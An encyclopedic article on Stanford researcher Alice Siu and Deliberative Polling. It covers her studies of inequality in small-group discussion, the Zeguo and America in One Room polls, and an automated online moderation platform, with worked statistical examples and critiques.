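# Alice Siu, Stanford researcher in deliberative democracy

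## Siu's career and how a Deliberative Poll works

Alice Siu is a researcher at Stanford University who studies deliberative democracy, the theory that democratic decisions should rest on informed and inclusive discussion among citizens. She is associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and a senior research scholar at the Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), which houses the lab. Most of her work concerns one method, the Deliberative Poll. Researchers survey a representative sample of the public, bring those people together to read about an issue, discuss it and question experts, and then survey them again. Her colleague James Fishkin came up with the idea in 1988. According to the lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have run more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

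A Deliberative Poll suits questions on which most people have had no reason to form a view. A conventional poll will produce a percentage on electricity planning or data protection even if the respondents have never thought about either. The lab attributes this lack of thought to rational ignorance, the social scientists' term for not studying an issue because one citizen's opinion has so little effect on policy. Anyone consulting the public on a technical matter must therefore choose between specialists, who know the subject but are unlike the public, and a representative sample, which resembles the public but may know very little. Siu has spent her career studying whether a few hours or days of organised discussion can make such a sample better informed, and in recent years she has used the method with technology companies on questions about AI.

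### Education and posts

Siu earned all her degrees at Stanford: bachelor's degrees in economics and in public policy, a master's in political science, and a doctorate from the Department of Communication. Her doctoral work focused on political communication, deliberative democracy and public opinion, according to CDDRL's *Alice Siu*. Her 2009 dissertation was titled *Look Who's Talking: Examining Social Influence, Opinion Change and Argument Quality in Deliberation*. That September, she wrote a 37-page paper on the same theme, *Look Who's Talking* (Siu, 2009), in which she analyzed transcripts of five Deliberative Polls to see who spoke and who influenced whom. She complained that "we know relatively little about what actually happens in deliberation", which left supporters and critics arguing without much evidence.

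She gave her affiliation on that paper as the Center for Deliberative Democracy, the lab's earlier name. Fishkin had directed a predecessor at the University of Texas at Austin and moved it to Stanford on 1 September 2003. By the summer of 2017 Siu was the center's deputy director, the title the journal *Dædalus* gave her when it published her essay *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (2017).

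It is less clear when Siu's title changed from deputy director to associate director. Stanford News' *Stanford students put deliberative democracy into action* used the newer title in 2021, but she is listed as deputy director on the speaker page *Alice Siu* from Campus Compact, a higher-education network that hosted a webinar on her course in April 2022. On 1 July 2022, the center moved from the Department of Communication to CDDRL and took its present name, with Fishkin as director and Siu as associate director. CDDRL's announcement, *Reforming Our Public Dialogue*, describes her as "now" a senior research scholar. It also reports over 100 polls in 34 countries. The number of polls has grown by about half since then, but the geographical figures are not directly comparable because the newer one counts "jurisdictions" as well as countries.

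### Fishkin's part and Siu's

In the same announcement, Larry Diamond, a Stanford political scientist who works with the lab, referred to the method that Fishkin and Siu "have developed and applied worldwide". That description is generous to Siu and slightly inaccurate, because the method already existed when she began working with it. Fishkin originated it, owns the trademark and set out the theory in books such as *When the People Speak* (2009). The lab says he has also been director or academic adviser of every Deliberative Poll so far. The figure of 150 polls is not a count of events that Siu ran.

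Siu has studied whether men, white participants and better-off or better-educated people dominate the discussions and pull others towards their views. In five American polls, she found no consistent sign that they do. She also advises governments on how to use the method, and CDDRL lists leaders in China, Brazil and Argentina among those she has advised. According to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Our Team* page, she leads America in One Room, a series of national polls in the United States, and collaborates on the public consultations that Meta calls Community Forums.

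The same biography calls her "the voice and lead" of the lab's online discussion platform. A nurse from Albuquerque who joined one online poll told Democracy Journal that he had assumed the automated moderator's voice was Siu's.

Some of Siu's outside posts are with organisations that the lab works with. She is a board adviser to the Generation Lab, a research firm that helped recruit participants for a poll her students organised in 2021. She is also a board adviser to the Close Up Foundation, which runs civic education programmes, and honorary director of deliberation and panel studies at the Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute.

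That poll came out of her main course, Deliberative Democracy Practicum: Applying Deliberative Polling. Stanford University's list of her teaching, *Alice Siu*, includes the practicum every autumn from 2021 to 2024. Students in the spring 2021 class chose the topics, prepared the questionnaires for both surveys, analysed the data and wrote the report. Siu taught them with Luke Terra of the university's Haas Center for Public Service. Their event, Shaping Our Future, drew 617 people aged 18 to 29 to a weekend of online discussion. Support for a minimum wage that varies with the regional cost of living fell from 81.6% to 61.6% after participants raised the concern that firms would move to places with lower wages. The share with no opinion on a proposed Civilian Climate Corps dropped from 34.4% to 4.7%.

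Siu called the fall in "no opinion" answers "a huge feat for democracy". It at least shows clearly that the method leads people to form opinions on a question few have considered. But those opinions are not necessarily better informed, and the sample, about 60% Democrats and 7% Republicans, was not nationally representative.

Siu also teaches a summer course on AI and deliberative democracy with Ashish Goel, the Stanford engineer whose team built the online platform with the lab. In autumn 2026 she taught an online Stanford Continuing Studies course for schoolteachers on running structured discussions of contentious issues in class. The schools work is part of the lab's broader current aim, which she described in a TEDxStanford talk as an attempt to "bring deliberation to scale", according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Polling*.

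### The steps of a Deliberative Poll

A Deliberative Poll begins like any other survey. Researchers draw a random, representative sample, give its members a questionnaire, and only then invite the respondents to the event. The organisers therefore have answers from people who stayed at home as well as from those who came, and can check how far the two groups differ. In-person events typically bring together 200 to 300 people, though the 1996 National Issues Convention in the United States had 466.

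The participants in a Deliberative Poll never match the population perfectly. In her 2017 essay, Siu compared participants in five American polls with respondents to the 2004 National Election Study, a large academic survey. The poll participants were on average 52% male and 18% nonwhite, while the survey respondents were 47% male and 28% nonwhite. The ten-point gap on race is not small, but the two groups were close in age and income. The match is still much better than it would be at an open public meeting, where activists and enthusiasts select themselves.

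Before the event, participants receive briefing materials. In a short definition of the method for the website openDemocracy, Fishkin and Luskin write that these lay out the arguments for and against each policy proposal. Siu adds that both sides of the issue agree on the text. She also says that people who know the organisers picked them personally for a special occasion usually read at least some of it, and so encounter arguments they would otherwise avoid.

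At the event, the organisers randomly assign participants to small groups, usually of about 8 to 15 people, each with a trained moderator. Online, software can moderate instead. The center tells moderators to encourage everyone to talk, express no opinions, take no show of hands, bring in no outside information, and intervene as little as possible, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), a chapter for a book that Siu is editing. Moderators also do not correct false statements. This prevents them from correcting one side more often than the other, but an error can last the whole session unless another participant, the briefing materials or an expert corrects it.

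Each group must then agree on questions for the plenary session, where experts and politicians with competing views answer them in front of all the participants. There isn't time to answer every question, so the group has to work out which ones would help its members most. Siu thinks that drafting questions together also helps people learn what the others in the room care about, at a stage when they are unlikely to confront one another over their opposing views.

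After the last session, the participants answer the original questions again. The lab calls these answers considered opinions, meaning what people think about an issue once they have learned about it and discussed it under good conditions. The lab also treats the changes as "the conclusions the public would reach" if it had the same opportunity. This claim about a hypothetical public depends on all the earlier steps, especially who turned up and how balanced the materials were.

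The organisers never ask participants to agree, and each person fills in a questionnaire separately. This gives dissenters less reason to yield than they would have on a jury, where members who hold out come under pressure because the group has to reach a verdict. Siu's 2017 essay discusses a related worry from the critical theorist Nancy Fraser, that group discussion tends to turn many individual opinions into one group opinion, which may simply be the opinion of whoever talks most. Individual answers can also be added up into percentages that show the size of the minority, whereas joint statements negotiated by twenty groups would not show what share of the public would support any of them. The drawback is that a Deliberative Poll produces a distribution of opinion that somebody else has to interpret, while other kinds of citizens' panel often end with agreed recommendations that a minister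 can accept or reject.

### What the control group adds

Opinions also shift for reasons unrelated to the event. A scandal or a party leader's change of position can move everyone's answers a little. On its introductory page, the lab reports selected results as figures from before and after the event, with the difference between them. In Sofia in 2007, for instance, the share of participants who agreed that Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%. Readers cannot tell from these figures alone how much of the fall came from the discussions. To find out, the researchers need a control group of people who answer the same surveys at about the same times but do not take part. All five polls in Siu's 2017 essay had one.

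An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose the question is whether a city should build a new tram line.

| Invented example | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in favour | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Control group in favour | 41% | 44% | +3 points |

The control group moved by 3 points without any discussion, so the analyst subtracts that drift from the participants' change:

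(55 − 40) − (44 − 41) = 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points.

The estimated effect of taking part is 12 points. The two groups did not need to start at exactly the same level, because the calculation compares changes. It does assume that the participants would also have moved by 3 points if they had stayed at home.

That assumption would be reasonable, apart from sampling error, if chance alone decided who attended. But people usually decide for themselves whether to accept the invitation, and those who accept may differ from those who decline, for example by following the news more closely. Suppose that in the tram case newspaper coverage alone would have raised such people's support for the project by 8 points. The true effect of the event would then be 15 minus 8, or 7 points, and the published 12 would be too high. The published figure could also be too low, if the people who came held firmer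 views than the control group and would not have changed them at all without the event. The first survey offers a partial check, since it shows whether the two groups began with similar opinions and backgrounds, but it cannot show how their opinions would have changed without the event.

People who drop out also complicate the results. Gelauff and his co-authors count 727 people whom the platform assigned to at least one discussion in the May 2021 student poll, compared with 617 in the university's account. They explain that published reports generally cover only people who completed both surveys. If the people who left early were those the discussion failed to interest, the results from the remaining participants will make it look more persuasive than it was.

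One remedy is to have everyone deliberate, but on different topics. Gelauff and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Arnesen and others that compared two such groups, using online deliberations in Norway. Each group can serve as the control for the other's topic, and everyone in the comparison has agreed to attend. If topics are assigned at random, the difference between the groups is a sound estimate of how discussion affected the people who came. It doesn't show whether discussion would have had the same effect on those who declined the invitation.

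## Who speaks and who persuades in deliberation

A control group can show that an event changed people's opinions, but not how. Participants may have weighed the arguments or deferred to whoever sounded most confident, and the percentages before and after would look the same either way. In *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (2017), Siu used transcripts to look for deference, particularly to people already privileged outside the event.

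### The inequality objection

The critics Siu answers were partly replying to Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who pictured a public sphere where private citizens debate common affairs and the better argument prevails. Nancy Fraser thought this impossible in an unequal society. She argued that even if people agree to talk as equals, they cannot "bracket" their differences in status, because they bring their habits with them. Men interrupt women, talk longer and more often, and ignore what women say.

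Iris Marion Young, a political theorist, objected to the standard of good argument. Young wrote that in most real discussions, assertive and confrontational speech counts for more than tentative or conciliatory speech, which favours men. Counting only reasons also disadvantages people who make their case by telling stories or describing their own experience. In the 1997 article "Against Deliberation", Lynn Sanders worried that articulate people who use most of the limited discussion time would probably persuade the most.

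Jury research, much of it with mock juries, gave the critics some support. As Siu summarises it, men talked more than women, and jurors with more education, higher incomes or higher-status jobs talked more than the rest. The foreperson was almost always a man. Jurors who made more remarks also had more influence on the others. Better-educated jurors discussed the facts more often but contributed only slightly more facts.

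Later findings are similar. Young Jee Kim notes in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* (2025) that jurors of colour changed their opinions more often than white jurors did, and that when people in São Tomé and Príncipe deliberated with little structure, educated group leaders strongly influenced those with less schooling. Siu wanted to know whether the same patterns appear in a Deliberative Poll, which, unlike a jury, does not have to reach a verdict and is not chaired by one of its participants.

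### Who talked in the five polls

She had transcripts from five American polls held between 2002 and 2005, with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. One poll, on foreign policy, was held face to face in 2003. The other four were online and covered foreign policy (2002), the primaries (2004), the general election (2004), and health care and education (2005). Online participants could hear one another but saw only icons on the screen. They queued to speak, and a human moderator could mute them or rearrange the queue. Each online group met for five to six hours in total over several weeks.

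Siu counted the minutes each participant spoke, the words they used and the statements they made. Men and women did not differ significantly on any of the three. People with higher incomes spoke for longer and used more words, but spoke less often. In the primaries poll, white participants made more statements than nonwhite participants without using more words or time.

In the health care and education poll, nonwhite participants talked considerably more than white participants. On average, they spoke for 20 minutes compared with 13, used 2,587 words compared with 1,742, and made 16 statements compared with 12. This was the only case in which one group led on all three measures, and it was the opposite of what the critics would predict.

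These results probably come from only two polls, although Siu presents them as coming from all five. She explains in an endnote that the transcripts of the other three did not identify individual speakers, so nobody can work out how long men or women talked. The income result comes from only one of those two polls, because the other had no income data. Siu also concedes that talking a lot may not be a sign of power, since the most powerful person in a meeting often says the least.

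### Whose opinions the groups moved towards

Privileged participants could be more persuasive even if they talked no more than anyone else, so Siu checked whether opinion in each small group moved closer to or further from their average view. She scored a move closer as 1 and a move away as 0. An average near 0.5 would mean the groups were as likely to move one way as the other.

| Whose opinion | Average share moving closer | Range across the polls |
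|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.515 | 0.438 to 0.558 |
| People with a four-year degree or more | 0.542 | 0.448 to 0.714 |
| People with incomes of $60,000 or more | 0.526 | 0.479 to 0.617 |
| White participants | 0.484 | 0.438 to 0.563 |

The averages are close to 50 percent, but the range for education is wider than the others, as Siu acknowledges. At the top of that range, groups moved towards the graduates' opinion about five times in seven. Graduates may therefore have swayed the groups in one of the five polls, which the average would not show. Siu gives no significance test for any of these shares.

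The measure also has two weaknesses that affect every row. It counts tiny and large shifts equally, and it cannot separate deference from learning. If graduates began closer to the position that the briefing materials and experts best supported, everyone else might move towards them by becoming better informed. A group might also defer to its graduates on one issue and move away from them on another because of what an expert said, and the two shifts would cancel out.

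### Whether talking more brings influence

Siu then asked whether people who talk more have more influence, whatever their status. To find out, she calculated the average opinion in each group, weighted by how much each person had participated. She left out the person whose change of opinion she was trying to explain.

An invented group of three shows how this works. Ana, Ben and Carla rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before they discuss it. Ana gives it 4, Ben 8 and Carla 2. Ben then talks for 15 minutes and Carla for 5. The ordinary average of the two people Ana listens to is (8 + 2) / 2 = 5. The weighted average is

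(15 × 8 + 5 × 2) / (15 + 5) = 130 / 20 = 6.5.

Ben's extra talking has pulled the figure towards his own view. If talking brings influence, people in Ana's position should tend to end up more favourable when the weighted average is high and less favourable when it is low. Siu tested this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding others fixed:

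change in opinion = a + b × (weighted average of the others) + c × (own starting opinion) + d × (knowledge).

The critics would expect b to be positive. Siu reports five coefficients, only two of which are positive and none statistically significant. She concludes that people who participated more did not influence the outcome more than those who participated less.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The regressions again cover only two of the five polls, because the others lack speaker identities. With a nonsignificant coefficient, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a fairly large one, and Siu reports neither the coefficients' sizes nor their margins of error. It is also unclear what the five coefficients are. She attributes the odd number to missing income data, but income is not one of the three variables in the model she describes.

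Her results were similar when she repeated the analysis without the weights. She takes this as further evidence that talking more makes no difference. But it also means that the regression found no clear effect of the group's opinions at all. It would be surprising if hours of discussion had no effect on anyone, so the test may have been too weak to detect influence.

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, did find influence in what appears to be one of the same polls, the online one on the 2004 primaries. For *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (2015), he and a team of coders recorded who addressed whom in 15 small groups and whether each statement came with a justification. On all four issues he could test, people who received more justified statements from more liberal members became more liberal. People who received more of them from more conservative members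 became more conservative on three of the four. These are correlations, and Westwood assumed that speakers argued for the side they had taken in the survey. Still, they suggest that justified statements addressed to a particular person can persuade, even if talking time does not.

Westwood's results also support Siu's view on privilege. He reports in a note that statements from people with more education had no effect on attitudes, so the poll's persuasive participants may well have been no more privileged than the others.

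### Who gave reasons

Siu used a different test for Young's worry about styles of argument, sorting statements by whether they gave no reason, one reason, or two or more. For example, "I support free trade" gives no reason, while saying that free trade eliminates American jobs counts as one.

Groups that knew more about the subject beforehand gave more reasons. Gender, income and party made no difference. Groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons. So did groups with more white members, although the difference in statements with two or more reasons was not significant for them. Younger groups made more statements with at least two reasons. Siu suggests that people who are sure of their standing may feel less need to justify themselves.

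That is possible, but she compared groups, not individuals. A group with many graduates might give few reasons because the graduates don't bother to, or because the other members say less when graduates are present. The second explanation would be much closer to what Fraser and Young feared.

### Language, status and the design of the event

Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton, political scientists at Michigan and Pennsylvania, published a broader criticism in the same issue of *Dædalus*. In *Inequality is Always in the Room* (2017), they argue that language itself carries power. Listeners judge speakers by their race, sex, age and clothes before they say anything, then tune out much of what they say. Skilled speakers will sway the other participants unless the rules prevent it. An agreement that people reach out of fatigue or fear can look the same from outside as one they reach through understanding,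 so Lupia and Norton doubt that we can learn much about whether a discussion was fair from changes in opinion.

Although they do not mention Siu's study, their argument exposes a gap in it, because how much a person speaks does not show how much others listen. Kim cites a 2021 experiment by Beauvais in which identical arguments carried less authority when they seemed to come from a woman, a difference that counting words would not detect.

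On average, groups moved towards the opinions of privileged participants only slightly more than half the time, which suggests that status did not routinely bring influence. Forced agreement is also less of a concern in a Deliberative Poll, where nobody has to agree. Lupia and Norton themselves recommend leaving some differences unresolved. They also want participants to recognise imbalances of power and try to correct them, and they want the people affected to accept the measures of success. Siu's tests do not meet that last condition, since she relied on counts and surveys and did not report whether the less privileged participants felt heard.

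Siu doesn't deny that inequality distorts ordinary discussion, but she argues that good design can largely prevent this distortion. She credits near-random selection, balanced briefing materials, experts from both sides, and the shared task of writing questions. She considers moderators who encourage everyone to speak and keep the tone courteous "perhaps most important".

This is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because all five polls had these features. There was no poll without moderators, for example, to compare them with. She also leaves out the fact that participants in four of the five polls could not see each other. Westwood thinks the voice-only format probably hid many signs of status. If he is right, part of Siu's result may come from the technology of 2004 and might not hold in person or on video.

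### What later transcripts add

Kim, a communication researcher at Stanford, tested the same objection on Shaping Our Future, the 2021 online poll of young Americans. Siu's lab supplied the data and helped create the software that identified arguments, but she is not an author of the study. Kim analysed 9,810 speeches in 116 small groups, counting each day's groups separately because participants changed groups between the two days.

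The results on participation contradict Siu's. Men spoke 34% longer than women and nonbinary participants on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke 22% longer than others on the first day and 27% longer on the second. Men and white participants also made more arguments with a stated justification, whereas Siu found the opposite racial pattern in reason-giving. People with less education than the typical college student were more likely to say nothing on the first day, but those who spoke on the second day talked longer than the students.

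Kim's margins of error for speaking time are too narrow because the model greatly understates the variation between individuals. The gaps in speaking turns are in the same direction, though, with men taking 27% more turns on the first day and 33% more on the second. But gender, race and education together explained only a few per cent of the variation in how long people spoke.

Kim's results on influence are much closer to Siu's. Groups moved towards the prior opinion of their privileged members in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how Kim defined privilege. They moved towards the men's prior opinion in 248 of 448 cases. If the cases were independent, chance alone would produce a figure at least that high only a little more than 1% of the time. But each group discussed several proposals, so the cases are not independent, and the result is weak evidence of a small lean towards men. Kim also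 found no consistent sign that people gave way to the most expressive quarter of their group. On a regional minimum wage and a wealth tax, however, less educated participants seemed to feel more pressure to conform.

Men talked more in 2021 but not in Siu's polls, perhaps because the 2021 participants were mostly students or because software replaced the trained moderators Siu considers so important. Gelauff and colleagues describe how the platform privately prompts quiet participants to speak, but this may be less effective than a human moderator. The events differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

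*Beyond Polarization*, by Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (January 2026), examines what persuaded people at the same event. Siu did not co-write this paper either. Language models rated 6,232 statements for how well they justified their point, how new they were, and how far they supported the proposal, from 0 for opposition to 2 for agreement. Groups whose statements averaged one point higher on support shifted about 1.6 points further in favour on the survey's scale of 0 to 10. Among members who had said nothing on the topic, the difference was about 1.2 points.

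The link was stronger where speakers justified their views better, while novelty made no detectable difference. The models scored justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes. This bears on Young's objection that deliberation would undervalue stories and personal experience, since here they were associated with more persuasion.

These findings qualify Siu's regression more than they contradict it. She measured people's prior opinions and how much they talked, whereas Goyal and colleagues measured what people said. A talkative participant may spend the time asking questions or making the other side's case, so speaking time multiplied by prior opinion is a poor measure of the arguments a group heard. One weakness of the 2026 study is that the event had no control group. Participants could have changed their minds while reading the briefing materials and then spoken accordingly,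 although the result for silent members makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

Goyal and colleagues deliberately left out demographic data, so they cannot say whether a well-supported argument is equally persuasive whoever makes it. Kim has demographic data for the same event but did not test this. Combining the two would test Fraser's and Young's objection more directly than any of these studies has so far.

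## Polls around the world and the move online

In April 2005, while still a graduate student, Siu helped with a Deliberative Poll in Zeguo, a manufacturing township in China's coastal Zhejiang province. Officials there had promised to fund the public works that a sample of residents rated highest, whereas the five American polls whose transcripts she studied did not decide anything. Siu took part as Fishkin's research assistant, according to Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call* (2006). She told the magazine that no government had accepted the results of a Deliberative Poll before. The organisers' paper, *Public Consultation through Deliberation in China*, makes the narrower claim that Zeguo was the first case they knew of in which a government ran the poll itself and then carried out the results. It adds that power companies in Texas had already acted on such polls.

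### Choosing public works in Zeguo

The township had a list of 30 projects, including roads, bridges, parks and sewage works, which would cost about 137 million yuan in total. It had about 40 million, enough for ten to twelve of them. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010), which Siu co-wrote, describes how the residents chose.

The organisers drew 275 residents at random from the household registration list and paid participants 50 yuan each, then about six dollars. Of those drawn, 269 answered the first questionnaire, 257 came on the day and 235 completed the final questionnaire, rates that very few surveys match. But households had some say over which member took part, and about two-thirds of the participants were men. Later Chinese polls fixed this by sampling individuals from the electoral list. Registration lists in China also normally cover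 only permanent residents, so the sample probably missed the migrants who made up half of the township's population.

The participants spent one day in 16 small groups, moderated by local schoolteachers, and in plenary sessions with experts. Before and after, they rated the importance of each project from 0 to 10. The average rating rose from 7.5 to 9.1 for a sewage plant at Danyan and from 8.3 to 9.2 for Wenchang Main Avenue, a new road through several villages. It fell from 5.2 to 3.5 for the second stage of Wenchang Park, a sort of town square meant to improve the town's image.

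Fishkin and colleagues think the participants became more public-spirited. They scored each project from 1 to 5 for how much of the township it would benefit, and found a correlation of 0.655 between that score and the change in participants' rating of it. The correlation is a good deal weaker without four sewage and environmental projects, which all scored 5 and gained support. A resident who only wanted clean water at home would also have rated the sewage works highly, so the correlation is not strong evidence of public spirit.

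The study also reports no control group, and the comparisons for individual projects cover only 81 to 167 of the 235 participants, presumably because the rest did not rate the project both times, so it is hard to say how much the discussion changed anyone's mind. It is much clearer what the township did with the final ratings. Jiang Zhaohua, Zeguo's Communist Party secretary, had not expected sewage treatment to do so well or roads so badly. Only one of the 17 road projects reached the top ten. He still submitted the list of 12 projects to the local people's congress, where 84 of the 92 deputies approved it, as Stanford Magazine reported. By the time of the 2010 paper, the township had built all 12 and none of the lower-ranked projects.

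The obvious objection is that officials decided what the residents could choose from. Local officials designed the 30 projects, and a committee they had organised wrote the feasibility reports and drafted the briefing materials. The Stanford team helped with the materials and made sure each project came with arguments for and against. But participants could only rank the projects, and could not add one or ask for the money to be spent on something other than construction.

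A deeper worry is that consultation strengthens the officials who run it. Jiang himself said that he had given up some of the final say, but that "we gain more power back" because the process made decisions more legitimate and easier to carry out. A nearby town that gave land to chemical plants without consulting anyone had faced riots.

Fishkin and colleagues answer part of this well. At an ordinary public hearing in China, officials can fill the room with supporters or pick out the comments they like. Random sampling, balanced materials and a fixed rule for adding up the ratings make both much harder. They do not claim to know whether such polls help or hinder democracy. Residents might learn to expect a responsive government, or the polls might make undemocratic institutions more acceptable and so delay reform.

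They are right not to claim more. Zeguo's residents made a real gain when they got sewage works instead of the roads their leaders had expected them to want, but they got them because the party secretary kept his promise, and they could not have removed him if he had broken it. Even Yang Haikun, a sympathetic Chinese expert on administrative law, told the magazine that it was too early to use such hearings to judge officials' performance. The township kept using them for spending, holding another poll on infrastructure in 2006 and one on its whole budget in 2008. Most of the congress's deputies watched the 2008 poll and then adjusted the budget.

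### America in One Room

Siu said in 2006 that she wanted to find out whether American localities could do what Zeguo had done. Her best-known American project, America in One Room, was national, and no government had promised to act on it. It brought 526 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, near the start of the presidential primary season. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844 from its national panel.

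The participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on the 26 that divided the parties most. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats were at one end of a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), at least 15% of Republicans were at the other, and the majorities of the two parties were on opposite sides.

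The gap between the parties' averages narrowed most on these four:

| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government-funded bond for every newborn | 2.7, 1.4 | 6.8, 3.5 | 4.1, 2.2 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 7.9, 5.3 | 3.3, 2.4 | 4.7, 2.9 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.5, 5.7 | 1.9, 1.8 | 5.7, 3.9 |
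| Require Congress to approve sending troops into combat | 4.1, 5.4 | 8.7, 8.5 | 4.6, 3.1 |

(The gaps use unrounded averages.)

Over one weekend, Democratic support for the newborn bonds fell from 62% to 21%, and Republican support for sending undocumented immigrants home first fell from 79% to 40%. The parties did not usually meet in the middle. On both of these proposals they moved in the same direction, and the gap shrank because one of them moved further. The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals and slightly apart on a Green New Deal.

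The participants also came to like the other party more. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings and views on the proposals barely changed.

Fishkin and colleagues had expected this from psychological research on contact between hostile groups. Prejudice tends to fall when people meet as equals and work on a common task with institutional support. Writing questions for the experts gave participants such a task. People with the most extreme opinions warmed the most, perhaps because they had had the least serious contact with the other side before. But the most striking figure, a rise of 24 degrees, comes from only ten Republicans.

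### What lasted

The organisers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months later, and around the presidential election that November. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), another paper Siu co-wrote, combines views on the 26 proposals into one score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average fell from 4.14 to 3.87 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.05 by July. Compared with the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seems to have vanished. The warmer feelings towards the other party had largely faded too.

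The authors do not think this fading matters for a public consultation, which is meant to find out what people conclude while the arguments are fresh. That seems right, since a government that wants informed advice on a budget doesn't need the advisers to remember it a year later. But the fading is a serious problem for the hope that deliberation will make a whole country less polarised.

In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. In the control group, the figures were 44.6% and 40.8%, a gap of 4 points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress, and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing.

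To test this, the authors estimated how much of the effect on voting passed through each of these changes. In the simplest version of the method, if attending raises attention to the campaign by *a*, and each unit of attention raises the chance of voting by *b*, then the effect through attention is

*a* × *b*.

Attention, knowledge and confidence seemed to make people more likely to vote, but none of them had a clear effect on the intention to vote for Biden. The participants' leftward shift over the weekend had a clear effect on that intention, but raised its probability by only about 2 percentage points. Support for Biden was 15 points higher among participants than in the control group, so the awakening explains little of the difference.

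Some of the remaining difference between the groups may have existed before the participants went to Dallas. NORC recruited both groups from the same panel, but the participants started out about a third of a point more liberal on the ten-point score. They were also better educated, and their share of Republicans was about 5 percentage points lower. To allow for this, the researchers used the control group to build a model that predicts a person's vote from their background and their 2019 opinions, including those of Biden and Trump. When they applied it to the participants, it was accurate for most of them but predicted too few Biden votes among people with moderate to slightly liberal views.

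That is better evidence than the raw gap, and it suggests that the weekend affected some votes. But the participants chose to attend, so they may have differed in ways that nobody measured. The result also comes from only one American election, and I would want to see it repeated in a second before believing that a weekend's discussion can change votes a year later.

### A moderator made of software

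Even if the effects last, 526 people are a tiny part of the electorate, and flying more voters to Dallas would be very expensive. The 2021 and 2024 papers both end by recommending online discussion without human moderators. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which began in 2018, is meant to make that possible.

Ashish Goel's Crowdsourced Democracy Team built the platform. In their chapter on it, Lodewijk Gelauff and colleagues credit Sukolsak Sakshuwong with the software architecture, Gelauff with managing the product, and Goel with overseeing and funding the work. They thank Siu for arranging many of the collaborations with outside partners and for explaining what a Deliberative Poll needs from the software. They call her the "Voice of the Platform" in English and Chinese, so the nurse from Albuquerque was probably right that the voice he heard was hers. Siu also co-wrote an earlier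 account of the design, *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023).

The platform puts each small group into a video room and handles most of a moderator's tasks with a few simple rules. Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button and joins a queue that everybody can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds by default. Someone with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds while the speaker's clock is paused.

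If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets a prompt. A person who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private one, which may include an argument the group has hardly discussed. These arguments come only from the briefing materials. The software skips some prompts at random so that the developers can measure whether the prompts work.

Any participant can call a private vote on whether to leave a topic, and the group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree, with at least two in favour. The software suggests moving on when the allotted time is nearly up, and it allows every topic but the last to run 20% over before it ends the discussion. Human supervisors watch all the rooms at once. They handle technical problems and decide what to do about speech that the software or a participant has flagged as abusive.

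During testing, the developers considered a weighted queue that would have divided speaking time slightly more equally. Participants preferred the plain queue because they could see how it worked. The plain queue may have left speaking time less equal, given how much longer men spoke than women in the 2021 student poll.

### Choosing the questions

Participants usually spend the last 15 minutes of a session preparing questions for the experts. Each participant can submit one. The group ranks the questions, suggests improvements starting with the highest-ranked, and then ranks them again to choose two. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it.

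Suppose five people rank questions A, B and C, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points.

B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points.

C gets 2 × 1 = 2 points.

B wins even though most of the group put A first, because nobody put B last. The method favours questions the whole group finds useful over ones a bare majority loves.

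Dozens of groups still produce far too many questions for one plenary session. Traditionally a moderator, often a journalist, picks among them. In Zeguo, officials liked random sampling so much that they had a randomly chosen participant draw the questions from a bin. In 2026 Siu, Goel, Gelauff and three other researchers published a method for choosing a set of questions that represents what the groups asked. Gelauff and colleagues describe an algorithm that clusters similar questions and selects a short list that covers the clusters as well as possible. The listed questions can be ones that participants wrote, or an AI model can write one for each cluster.

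It takes minutes, so the organisers can send people straight to the plenary session before they start leaving. Using the participants' own wording seems safer to me. An AI-written question may cover more of what the groups wanted to know, but no group has discussed or approved it.

### Comparisons with human moderators

The best test so far comes from Finland, where 671 people discussed four citizens' initiatives on drug policy and fuel prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to meet in person or on Zoom, both with human moderators, or on the automated platform. All three groups had the same briefing materials and could question experts. Herne and Grönlund report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that people learned and changed their opinions in all three settings, and that opinions moved in the same direction. For instance, Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens'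 Parliament* that support for legalising cannabis rose, while support for cutting fuel taxes fell.

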